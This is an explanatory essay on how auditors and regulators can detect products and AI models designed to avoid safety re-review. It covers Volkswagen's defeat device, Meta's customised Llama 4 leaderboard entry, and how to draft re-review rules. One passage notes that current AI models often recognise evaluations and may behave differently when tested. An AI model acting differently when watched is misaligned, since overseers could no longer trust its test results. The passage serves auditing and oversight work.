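An auditor can trace a product's history to find a series of small changes that a count of finished products would miss. The auditor starts with the current version and records which earlier version the maker compared it with, what changed and how each performed, then repeats this back to the last version that had a full review. Researchers have used public records to trace the predicate networks of AI medical devices this way. For an AI model, the records would include system cards, release notes and any reports the developer has filed.

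Four permitted updates can add up to a large loss, as with the intensive care software described earlier. The auditor should be more suspicious if the four updates come within two months from a firm that used to release one every six months, or if the firm's other updates were usually much smaller. But engineers also have good reasons to release changes in small steps, because doing so makes it easier to find the cause when something breaks.

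The auditor may not need to determine the firm's motive, because a large loss of accuracy matters to users whether or not the firm planned it, and is a good reason to examine the current version in full. Missing records are a bigger obstacle, as they are with AI medical devices. Developers of general-purpose models often publish results from different tests for successive versions, so the auditor may need to run the old and new versions on the same cases.

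Public records are even less useful if a developer splits one training run into several parts, each below a reporting threshold. Under the EU's counting rules, the parts still count toward the model's total, but splitting the run could make that total harder for an authority to see. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, conclude that detecting this splitting is "probably both feasible and practical", assuming that cloud companies record large computing jobs and share the information.

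### Comparing internal reasons with official ones

The best evidence of motive is usually something an engineer wrote before anyone asked about it, as in the Boeing minutes and the San Onofre specification. An auditor should ask which alternative designs the engineers considered, why they rejected each one and when they recorded the reason, then compare the answers with what the maker told the regulator. A reason first recorded after the auditor's request deserves less trust.

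Documents are also limited as evidence. An email records what one employee thought, but the company may have had several reasons for its decision. The company may have described a design differently to the regulator because the regulator asked a narrower question. A company that expects an audit may also write less down.

An authority with inspection powers can get documents that the maker wouldn't volunteer. Under the AI Act, market surveillance authorities can obtain a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and its source code if other checks aren't enough. But an inspector has to know what to ask for, and a company may have millions of documents. A whistleblower can help by identifying the relevant meeting, file or rejected design.

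Whistleblower laws don't always protect people who report that a firm chose a design to avoid a review, because such designs are legal. The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as well as conduct that breaks it. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report violations or serious dangers. An engineer who reports such a design may therefore have less protection in California than in the EU.

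### Testing Volkswagen's diesels on the road

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official American emissions test for years while polluting heavily on the road. This was fraud, not an avoidance design, but the investigation's methods would also work on lawful designs, and its records are unusually complete.

American regulators measure a car's exhaust on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. The driver follows a published schedule of speeds, so any laboratory can repeat the test. A predictable test is fair to manufacturers, but it also lets a car's software recognise the test.

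In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the United States, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides were about to take effect. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed with the Department of Justice, supervisors realised they couldn't design an engine that would both meet the limits and attract enough customers. The engineers borrowed an idea from Audi's software. In May 2006 one of them warned colleagues that it was "pure" cycle-beating, meaning a way to detect and defeat the emissions test, and others objected that autumn. In November a supervisor told them to continue and, in substance, not to get caught.

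IAV, an engineering firm half-owned by Volkswagen, helped write the software. The firm admitted in its plea agreement with the Department of Justice that the people involved called it the "acoustic function", "switch logic" and "cycle beating". An auditor who searched the companies' files only for obvious terms could have missed some of the most important files.

The software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the official notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. If these readings matched the test, the car turned its emissions controls fully on. Otherwise it reduced them. Cars with the larger 3.0-litre engine injected less of a urea solution that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. The company could therefore fit a smaller tank, which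 left more room in the boot, and customers could drive further between services.

The software then began to cause faults. In 2012 engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on their exhaust systems. They changed the software so that cars would start in road mode and switch only when they detected a test. They also used the steering angle to make detection more reliable, because the steering wheel stays still during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen added this change to existing cars in a software update around 2014 and told regulators that it was an improvement. A regulator that relied on the maker's description to classify updates would have approved it without close review.

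The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, had meanwhile commissioned West Virginia University to test three European diesels in California. The award was only about $69,000, according to slides from the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019). The researchers fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on motorways, in cities and suburbs, and up and down hills. They also had the two Volkswagens tested on a dynamometer at the state's laboratory.

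The measurements in the table come from ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, and the limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre comes from UBC Wiki's *VW NOx emissions WVU*.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit |
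| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except about 10 times in the hills | Not tested |

The Jetta therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much per kilometre on the road as on the rollers. A broken part was an unlikely explanation, because the same car's emissions controls worked well in the laboratory. The BMW showed that a diesel could meet the limit in most ordinary driving.

These results still didn't prove that Volkswagen had cheated. The BMW also exceeded the limit in the hills, and *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* (Canis, Lattanzio and colleagues, 2016) mentions other diesels that polluted more on the road although nobody had accused their makers of using such software. American law also lets a manufacturer reduce emissions controls in some conditions, for instance to start the engine or protect it from damage. ICCT (2016) lists a further exception for emergency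 vehicles.

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. California's regulator asked the company increasingly specific questions and ran more tests, while Volkswagen blamed driving patterns and technical problems. The regulators then threatened not to approve the 2016 models. In August 2015 supervisors approved a script for employees to continue the concealment when they met the Californian officials. One employee ignored the script and told the officials that some of the cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer.

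The company admitted to using a defeat device on 3 September. In the weeks before, while its American lawyers were preparing an order to preserve files, employees in Germany began destroying documents. An authority therefore has good reason to secure a company's files before revealing how much it suspects.

The road tests raised the suspicion, but the explanation came only after pressure over the next approval and an employee's disclosure. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's summary, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company had sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. In 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. Canis and colleagues put the number of affected cars worldwide at 11 million.

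In September 2015 the EPA added screening for defeat devices to its checks and began testing other diesels. By 2 November it had accused Volkswagen of using the devices in its 3.0-litre cars as well. With the new screening, the agency took about six weeks to find software that the standard test had missed since the 2009 models.

### A customised Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model with a similar mismatch between the version people tested and the one they could use. Meta's announcement, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" on LMArena, the comparison site described earlier. That version ranked second, but the public version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

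LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The experimental version tended to write longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. Meta did call the version experimental, and it denied training its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Anyone could find the gap between the two versions by testing both, but learning how the team had chosen them required an insider's account.

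Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found the wider problem that developers could test variants privately, see all their scores and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before the Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 between January and March.

Choosing the best score exaggerates a model's quality even if all the variants are identical, because some score high by chance. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. If each score has a margin of error of about 20 points, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

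The leaderboard, now called Arena, replied that the difference between the two copies was within the normal margin of error. That is true, but a developer that picks the highest of many scores benefits from such error. Arena also estimated that the advantage was only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and would disappear as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives a larger gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, though elsewhere they give 100 points for 10. Arena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. Arena's estimate is more plausible for the gain from luck alone, but a developer whose variants really differ can gain more by choosing the one voters like best.

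Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. The researchers recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants each developer could test at once.

Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several private variants and see the results privately. But a developer that wants a model listed before its public release must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they aren't. Scores from private testing stay preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. The new votes remove the advantage of a lucky score, and the identity rule would have kept Meta's experimental version off the list. A developer can still tune the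 public version to please voters, though this may annoy customers who don't want emoticons in the model's responses.

### Varying the conditions of an AI test

An auditor can apply the same two checks to a regulated AI system by confirming that the tested version is the one on sale and by repeating the test on new cases after the developer has chosen the final version. The auditor can also use an ordinary customer account, so the developer doesn't know which requests are tests.

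Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 dangerous requests in the official test but only 80 of 100 similar requests written by real users. The auditor can reword the official requests without changing their meaning. If the model refuses only 80 of the reworded requests, it has probably learned the wording of the test. If it still refuses 98, the users' requests may be harder for some other reason.

Current models often recognise when they are being evaluated, as the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) describes in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor". A model may therefore behave differently in a test even if nobody at the company intended it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write their test-detecting software on purpose. An auditor who finds that a model behaves differently in tests should treat this as a safety problem straight away, but needs other evidence before accusing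 the developer of cheating.

The signs in the table justify a further check, not a finding against the maker.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Many products just below a line | Lower costs, standard hardware sizes, customer demand | Look for the same cluster before the rule, and see whether it moves with the line |
| Several small updates that together exceed the limit for review | Engineers fix faults as they find them | Run the current version and the last fully reviewed one on the same cases |
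| Comparison with an old or weak product | It is the closest match in function | Ask which newer products the maker considered, and compare with the best of them |
| Several training runs by one developer, each just below a reporting threshold | Separate experiments, or restarts after a failure | Ask which runs contributed to the final model, and check the answer against the computing records |
| A rejected safer design, with "needs approval" among the reasons | The design was also expensive or had technical faults | Ask outside engineers to assess the other reasons |
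| Different explanations inside the company and to the regulator | One author knew less, or answered a narrower question | Compare the dates and interview the engineers separately |
| Much better results in the official test than in use | Harder conditions, ageing parts, permitted protection of the product | Change one test condition at a time, and test a competitor's product in the same way |
| A tested version that differs from the one on sale | Late corrections before release | Repeat the test on the version that customers receive |

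## Writing a re-review rule that favours the safer design

Auditors can find a design made to avoid re-review only after a firm has built it, and they often can't establish why the firm chose it. A better rule would make the safer design more profitable from the start. The table lists seven ways to improve a simple rule that requires a full review whenever a product or a change crosses a set threshold. Each improvement has a drawback, and each gives firms a new way to fit their products to the rule.

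| Change to the rule | What it fixes | What it costs | What firms may do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties that grow gradually | The reward for stopping just short of a line | Accurate measurement of every product | Shave a little off at every level |
| A fixed standard of performance | Slow decline from one version to the next | Work to set, test and update the standard | Build to the test, or narrow the conditions it covers |
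| Adding up changes since the last full review | Large changes split into small ones | Continuous records | Secure a generous starting point |
| Review by calendar | Products that never change enough to need a review | Reviews of products that haven't changed | Release risky changes just after a review |
| Independent classification of changes | Firms judging their own changes | Fees, waiting and scarce experts | Look for a lenient classifier |
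| Immediate release of safety repairs | The cost of delay | Some bad repairs reach users | Label other changes as repairs |
| A general clause against avoidance | Designs that nobody foresaw | Uncertainty and lawsuits | Put less in writing |

### Gradual duties

Japanese carmakers added weight to cars because a single extra kilogram could qualify a car for a much easier fuel target. Duties that grow in proportion to risk, or to the regulator's measure of it, don't change sharply with such a small change in the design.

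Suppose a rule requires an outside evaluation costing €2 million for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that plans to use 1.04 × 10²⁵ can save €2 million by using about 5 per cent less compute. If the cost of the evaluation instead rose in proportion to compute, and reached €2 million at 10²⁵, the same cut would save only about €100,000, which would usually matter less than the developer's other reasons for choosing how long to train.

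Some duties can't be increased gradually. A developer can pay for 10 days of outside testing instead of 20, but it either reports an incident or doesn't. A drafter can apply cheap duties, such as keeping records and reporting incidents, to everyone and make only the expensive ones proportional. The regulator then has to measure every product accurately, whereas with a single threshold it needs accurate measurements only for products near the threshold.

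### A fixed standard and the conditions it covers

A fixed standard prevents the slow decline that is possible when each version is compared only with the last, because every version has to achieve the same result. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a way to set such a standard for neural networks, based on aviation certification. An authority first announces an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. The developer then tests the system without having to reveal how it works. The system needs a new certificate if the developer materially updates it or people start to use it in other conditions.

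For a system that recognises objects in images, the test has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of images that the system classifies correctly.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of each image, for example with added glare.
3. Record how confident the system is in its best wrong answer for each copy.
4. Fit a bell curve to these numbers, and use it to estimate how often a wrong answer would win.
5. Average the estimates over all the images and add a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is no higher than the acceptable probability.

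Levy and Perl illustrate this with a car's automatic emergency brake, which has to recognise pedestrians. They take aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours of operation and divide it among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise according to how often each occurs. The table shows the method with invented figures and a much looser limit of 10 failures per million images.

| Condition | Share of driving | Failures per million images in that condition | Contribution to the total |
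|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| Glare | 10% | 40 | 4 |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 200 | 2 |
| **All conditions** | | | **10** |

If the maker starts selling the car in a sunnier country, where drivers face glare 20 per cent of the time, the total rises to 14. The brake then needs a new review even though its software has not changed, and a rule triggered only by updates would not require one.

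The braking case is a proof of concept, with no measured failure rate for an actual brake, and its target is far beyond what the method can test. Levy and Perl set the margin for sampling error with a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality. For 99 per cent confidence it gives:

*images needed = ln(100) ÷ (2 × margin²)*

Testing to a margin of one in a billion requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73 years at a billion images a second. A margin of one in a thousand requires 2.3 million, which is feasible. The aviation limit is a rate per hour, but the test measures failures per image, so someone would also have to convert one into the other.

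The test starts from images that the system gets right, so it doesn't count pedestrians the system misses even in a clear picture. It also depends on the bell curve being a good fit, which it often isn't when the input is text with typing errors. In small networks where researchers could calculate the exact answer, the estimates were off by less than 1 per cent, but that gives little assurance if the limit is one in a billion.

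When a system's statistics fall short, Levy and Perl would let the developer narrow the conditions the certificate covers, as long as the certificate flags what it leaves out. This gives developers a reason to leave out the conditions in which their system does worst. For example, a developer could get a brake certified only for daylight without making it any safer at night. The authority should therefore base the conditions on how people drive. It should also require the car to detect when it has left those conditions and fall back on something safe, as Levy and Perl suggest.

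### Adding up changes

American air pollution law offers a working model. Under the usual method, an owner can make a series of changes to a plant without review if each one increases emissions by less than a "significant" amount, even if the total increase is large. A 2002 rule lets the owner instead accept a ten-year cap on the whole plant's emissions. The owner can then alter equipment freely, but every increase counts towards the cap, and exceeding it can trigger a review. A federal appeals court upheld this option in 2005, in a ruling published by FindLaw.

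The cap also rewards owners for cutting emissions, because they then have more room to expand later. In six pilot projects, plants emitted 27 to 83 per cent less than their caps allowed. These plants may not be typical, and the EPA expected reductions of only 10 to 33 per cent elsewhere. Environmental groups objected that owners could base the cap on a high-emission year from the previous ten and never have to cut emissions. The court accepted the EPA's view that this would affect few plants.

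An AI rule could allow the intensive care alarm described earlier to miss up to 20 more emergencies per 1,000 than at its last full review. The maker could use up this allowance in one update or ten, and would regain some of it by improving the software. A change plan approved in advance could include such an allowance. The regulator should set the starting point from recent tests, so that the maker can't choose a bad year as the baseline. It should also set a separate allowance for each group of patients, or the maker could offset extra misses among children with fewer among adults.

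Someone has to keep count of whatever is capped. Owners of capped plants need an EPA-approved monitoring system, and they report twice a year. A hospital alarm would need a similar record of the emergencies it missed, which is harder to collect than readings from a chimney.

### Review by calendar

A yearly review costs a firm the same whether or not it has changed its product, so the fee no longer discourages changes. Suppose the firm in the opening example, which had to choose between a full and a smaller redesign, pays €0.3 million for a review every year and can release either design without waiting. After the fee, it earns €0.7 million from the full redesign or €0.3 million from the smaller one, and loses €0.3 million if it changes nothing. Yearly reviews also cover older systems whose makers avoid review by never changing them.

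Illinois will be the first state to require such reviews of frontier AI developers. From 1 January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

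The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The audit report must explain any material departure from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls.

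The law requires only a compliance audit, which Morrison Foerster calls a "safety audit", and the auditor doesn't have to test any model. This matters for re-review because the developer defines "substantially modified" in its own published framework. An auditor can catch a developer that ignores its definition, but may find nothing to report if the developer follows a definition that is too narrow. The legislature could close this gap by asking auditors to test a sample of the updates that the developer classified as minor.

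A yearly audit also leaves long gaps. A developer that released a new version every ten weeks, roughly Anthropic's recent pace with Fable, would release about five between audits. An auditor who reviews the whole year can still find a problem, but people may have used the model for months by then. Illinois therefore sensibly keeps its disclosure duties for new and substantially modified models alongside the yearly audit.

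The audits also require expertise, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the field has about a year and a half to build the capacity for them. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins, which would also give auditors practice. Although the fee can't depend on the result, an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year may still be tempted to go easy on the developer. The state could remove that temptation by assigning the auditors.

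### Who classifies a change

Firms classify most changes themselves, so an authority needs records to check their decisions. In 2005 the same appeals court objected when the EPA exempted some plants from keeping records. Without them, regulators had no way to know whether a plant was breaking the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Upholds EPA Change of Air Pollution Policy*.

Firms could classify their own changes and have outsiders recheck a random sample. If the outsiders recheck 5 per cent, they have a 64 per cent chance of catching at least one error by a firm that misclassifies 20 changes. This is cheaper than having an independent body classify every change, since American nuclear plants alone make about 49,000 such decisions a year. Yew and colleagues also note that the AI Act limits outside assessment for now because certifiers have too little experience.

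That may not deter a firm with a single valuable change. In the opening example, calling the full redesign "minor" would save the firm €2.3 million in fees and delay. Suppose that a firm whose label is found to be wrong must withdraw the change, go through the review, and pay a fine on top of losing the saving. If the chance of a check were 5 per cent, the fine would have to exceed about €44 million for the firm to expect a loss from mislabelling. If the chance were 50 per cent, a fine of €2.3 million would be enough. A regulator that can fine a firm only €1 million would have to check about 70 per cent of such changes.

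Checks should therefore concentrate on changes that would be expensive to review, because firms have the most reason to mislabel them. The authority should choose the outside classifier and set a deadline of perhaps ten days, so that classification doesn't add another delay.

### Releasing safety repairs at once

The firm in the opening example chose the smaller redesign because waiting for a review of the full one would have cost it €2 million. If it can release a safety repair at once and have it reviewed later, that cost disappears. The figures are again in millions of euros.

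| | Full redesign | Smaller redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings for the firm | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Cost of review | −0.3 | 0 |
| Cost of delay | 0 | 0 |
| **Net result for the firm** | **0.7** | **0.6** |
| Harm spared to users | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The firm now prefers the full redesign by 0.1 million, and users gain 2 million of extra protection. That advantage to the firm disappears if it sees a 5 per cent chance that the later review will force a withdrawal costing 2 million. If the regulator also waived the fee for safety repairs, the firm would accept a withdrawal risk of up to 20 per cent.

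FDA already has a limited version of this for devices with premarket approval. FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* explains that a maker can make certain labelling and manufacturing changes that improve safety before the agency approves them. The maker must first explain the change to FDA and wait for the agency to acknowledge receipt. Extending this to software repairs would carry more risk, because a repair can cause new faults. A maker could limit the damage by releasing the repair to a few customers first and keeping the old version ready to restore.

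The fast route also gives firms a reason to label other changes as repairs. Suppose hospitals complain that the intensive care alarm goes off too often. The maker releases an update that cuts false alarms from 40 a day to 25 and calls it a safety repair, arguing that tired nurses ignore frequent alarms. That may be true, but the updated software also misses 140 of every 1,000 emergencies, up from 100.

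A reviewer can catch this by running both versions on the same recorded cases and measuring every harm that the original review covered, including those that the repair doesn't address. An update that makes any of these harms significantly worse should no longer qualify for the fast route. The maker should also have to identify the fault, supply evidence of it from before the update, and release the repair separately from any new features.

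The EPA once had a more lenient rule, which exempted projects that reduced one pollutant but increased another if the net effect was "environmentally beneficial". According to the ruling on FindLaw, the court struck down the exemption because Congress hadn't authorised it. The court added that Congress could reasonably have thought such trade-offs too hard to measure. A strict rule will sometimes delay a repair that prevents many deaths but causes a few extra false alarms, so the authority should be able to approve exceptions within days.

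### A general clause against avoidance

Firms will still find designs that the drafter didn't foresee. A general clause lets an authority demand a review when a design avoids triggering one but leaves the danger in place. Many countries have similar clauses in their tax laws.

The authority should have to show that the product would need a review without the feature, and that the feature does little to reduce the risk. It could show this for a bank that has its model feed a list of written rules. It could not for a lift manufacturer that uses AI to choose floors but leaves the brakes to a conventional mechanism, because the AI can't affect the brakes. A clause based on motive would be harder to enforce and would discourage the candid emails that are an auditor's best evidence.

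Such a clause makes the law less certain for honest firms too. The authority can reduce the uncertainty by giving binding answers before a product goes on sale and publishing them for other firms to follow. Yew and colleagues mention a more drastic alternative, extending the AI Act to ordinary software, which would make the Act harder to avoid, but they doubt that the public would support it.

### When a mixture of forbidden models passes

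A drafter can find some gaps mathematically before a rule takes effect. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, consider a regulator that sees only a system's outputs. It charges firms a fee to enter the market and gives them a licence whose value depends on test results. Ideally, every firm with a forbidden system would expect to lose money by entering, and every firm with a permitted one would expect to profit. They prove that a regulator can achieve this only if any random mixture of forbidden behaviours is also forbidden. (The forbidden set must also include its own boundary.)

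In their example, a test has three possible results, and the regulator forbids three models. Each forbidden model gives two of the results 35 per cent of the time each and the third 30 per cent. The table shows the expected results of 3,000 tests.

| | Result A | Result B | Result C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden model 1 | 1,050 | 1,050 | 900 |
| Forbidden model 2 | 1,050 | 900 | 1,050 |
| Forbidden model 3 | 900 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
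| One of the three at random each time | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An expected 900 would rarely come out as 1,000 by chance, so a regulator that compares the bottom row with each forbidden model separately concludes that the firm is using none of them, when it is using all three. In a simulation, this regulator granted the licence. When the regulator tested against every possible mixture of these models, the firm was better off staying out of the market. But a firm with a single harmless model that gives each result a third of the time would also have to stay out, because its outputs look the same.

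Singh and colleagues warn that checklists often have this gap. Suppose a hiring tool must be right about at least 80 per cent of men and 80 per cent of women. One model is right about 95 per cent of men and 70 per cent of women, and another is right about 70 per cent of men and 95 per cent of women, so both fail. A tool that picks one of them at random for each applicant is right 82.5 per cent of the time for both groups, and passes.

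This may not be an abuse, since both groups get the accuracy the rule demands. One fix that Singh and colleagues suggest, a weighted average across groups, would do more harm here than the gap it is meant to close. With equal weights and the same 80 per cent threshold, the first model would pass by itself, although it is wrong about 30 per cent of women.

The theorem assumes that the regulator can't see inside the service. A regulator with the power to ask which models a service uses and to test each one separately could tell the three forbidden models from the harmless one. That power is probably more useful for a re-review rule than a cleverer test.

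The same analysis shows why a firm shouldn't be able to retake a test cheaply. In one experiment, entry costs 15 and a licence is worth at most 250. At those prices, a firm with a bad model gains by taking a simple pass-or-fail test whenever its chance of passing by luck is above 6 per cent.

### The case for bright lines

Most of these remedies replace a clear rule with measurement or judgement, and there are good reasons to keep the clear rule. A firm that knows exactly which changes need a review can plan for the review before it designs anything. An official or a small firm without a legal department can apply the rule in minutes. Firms with the same product get the same answer, however good their lawyers are. Two courts disagreed on the same facts about Ford's vans when they applied the vaguer test of what a van was "principally designed for".

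Uncertainty about what counts as a safety repair can also bring back the delay that causes much of the problem. Suppose the firm in the opening example had to wait for an official to decide whether its full redesign qualified. If waiting cost more than €0.1 million, the firm would go back to the smaller redesign. A crude rule that the firm could apply immediately could therefore protect users better than a careful judgement that took three months.

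But the threshold for re-review has to measure something close to the harm. The EPA's 2003 rule would have exempted an equipment replacement at a power plant from review if it was cheap enough relative to the unit it belonged to. That rule would have been easy to apply, but the price of parts is a poor measure of pollution. When a court struck it down, the industry's spokesman Scott Segal said the ruling would "delay efficiency improvements", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Rejects EPA’s Loosening of Air Rule*. A cap on the whole plant's emissions is just as clear, and it measures pollution directly while still letting owners make those improvements.

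AI regulators often can't measure harm directly, so they use stand-ins such as training compute. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers state what a threshold is for, and keep the power to change what is measured as well as the cutoff. Firms would lose some predictability, though less if the regulator announced each change a year ahead.
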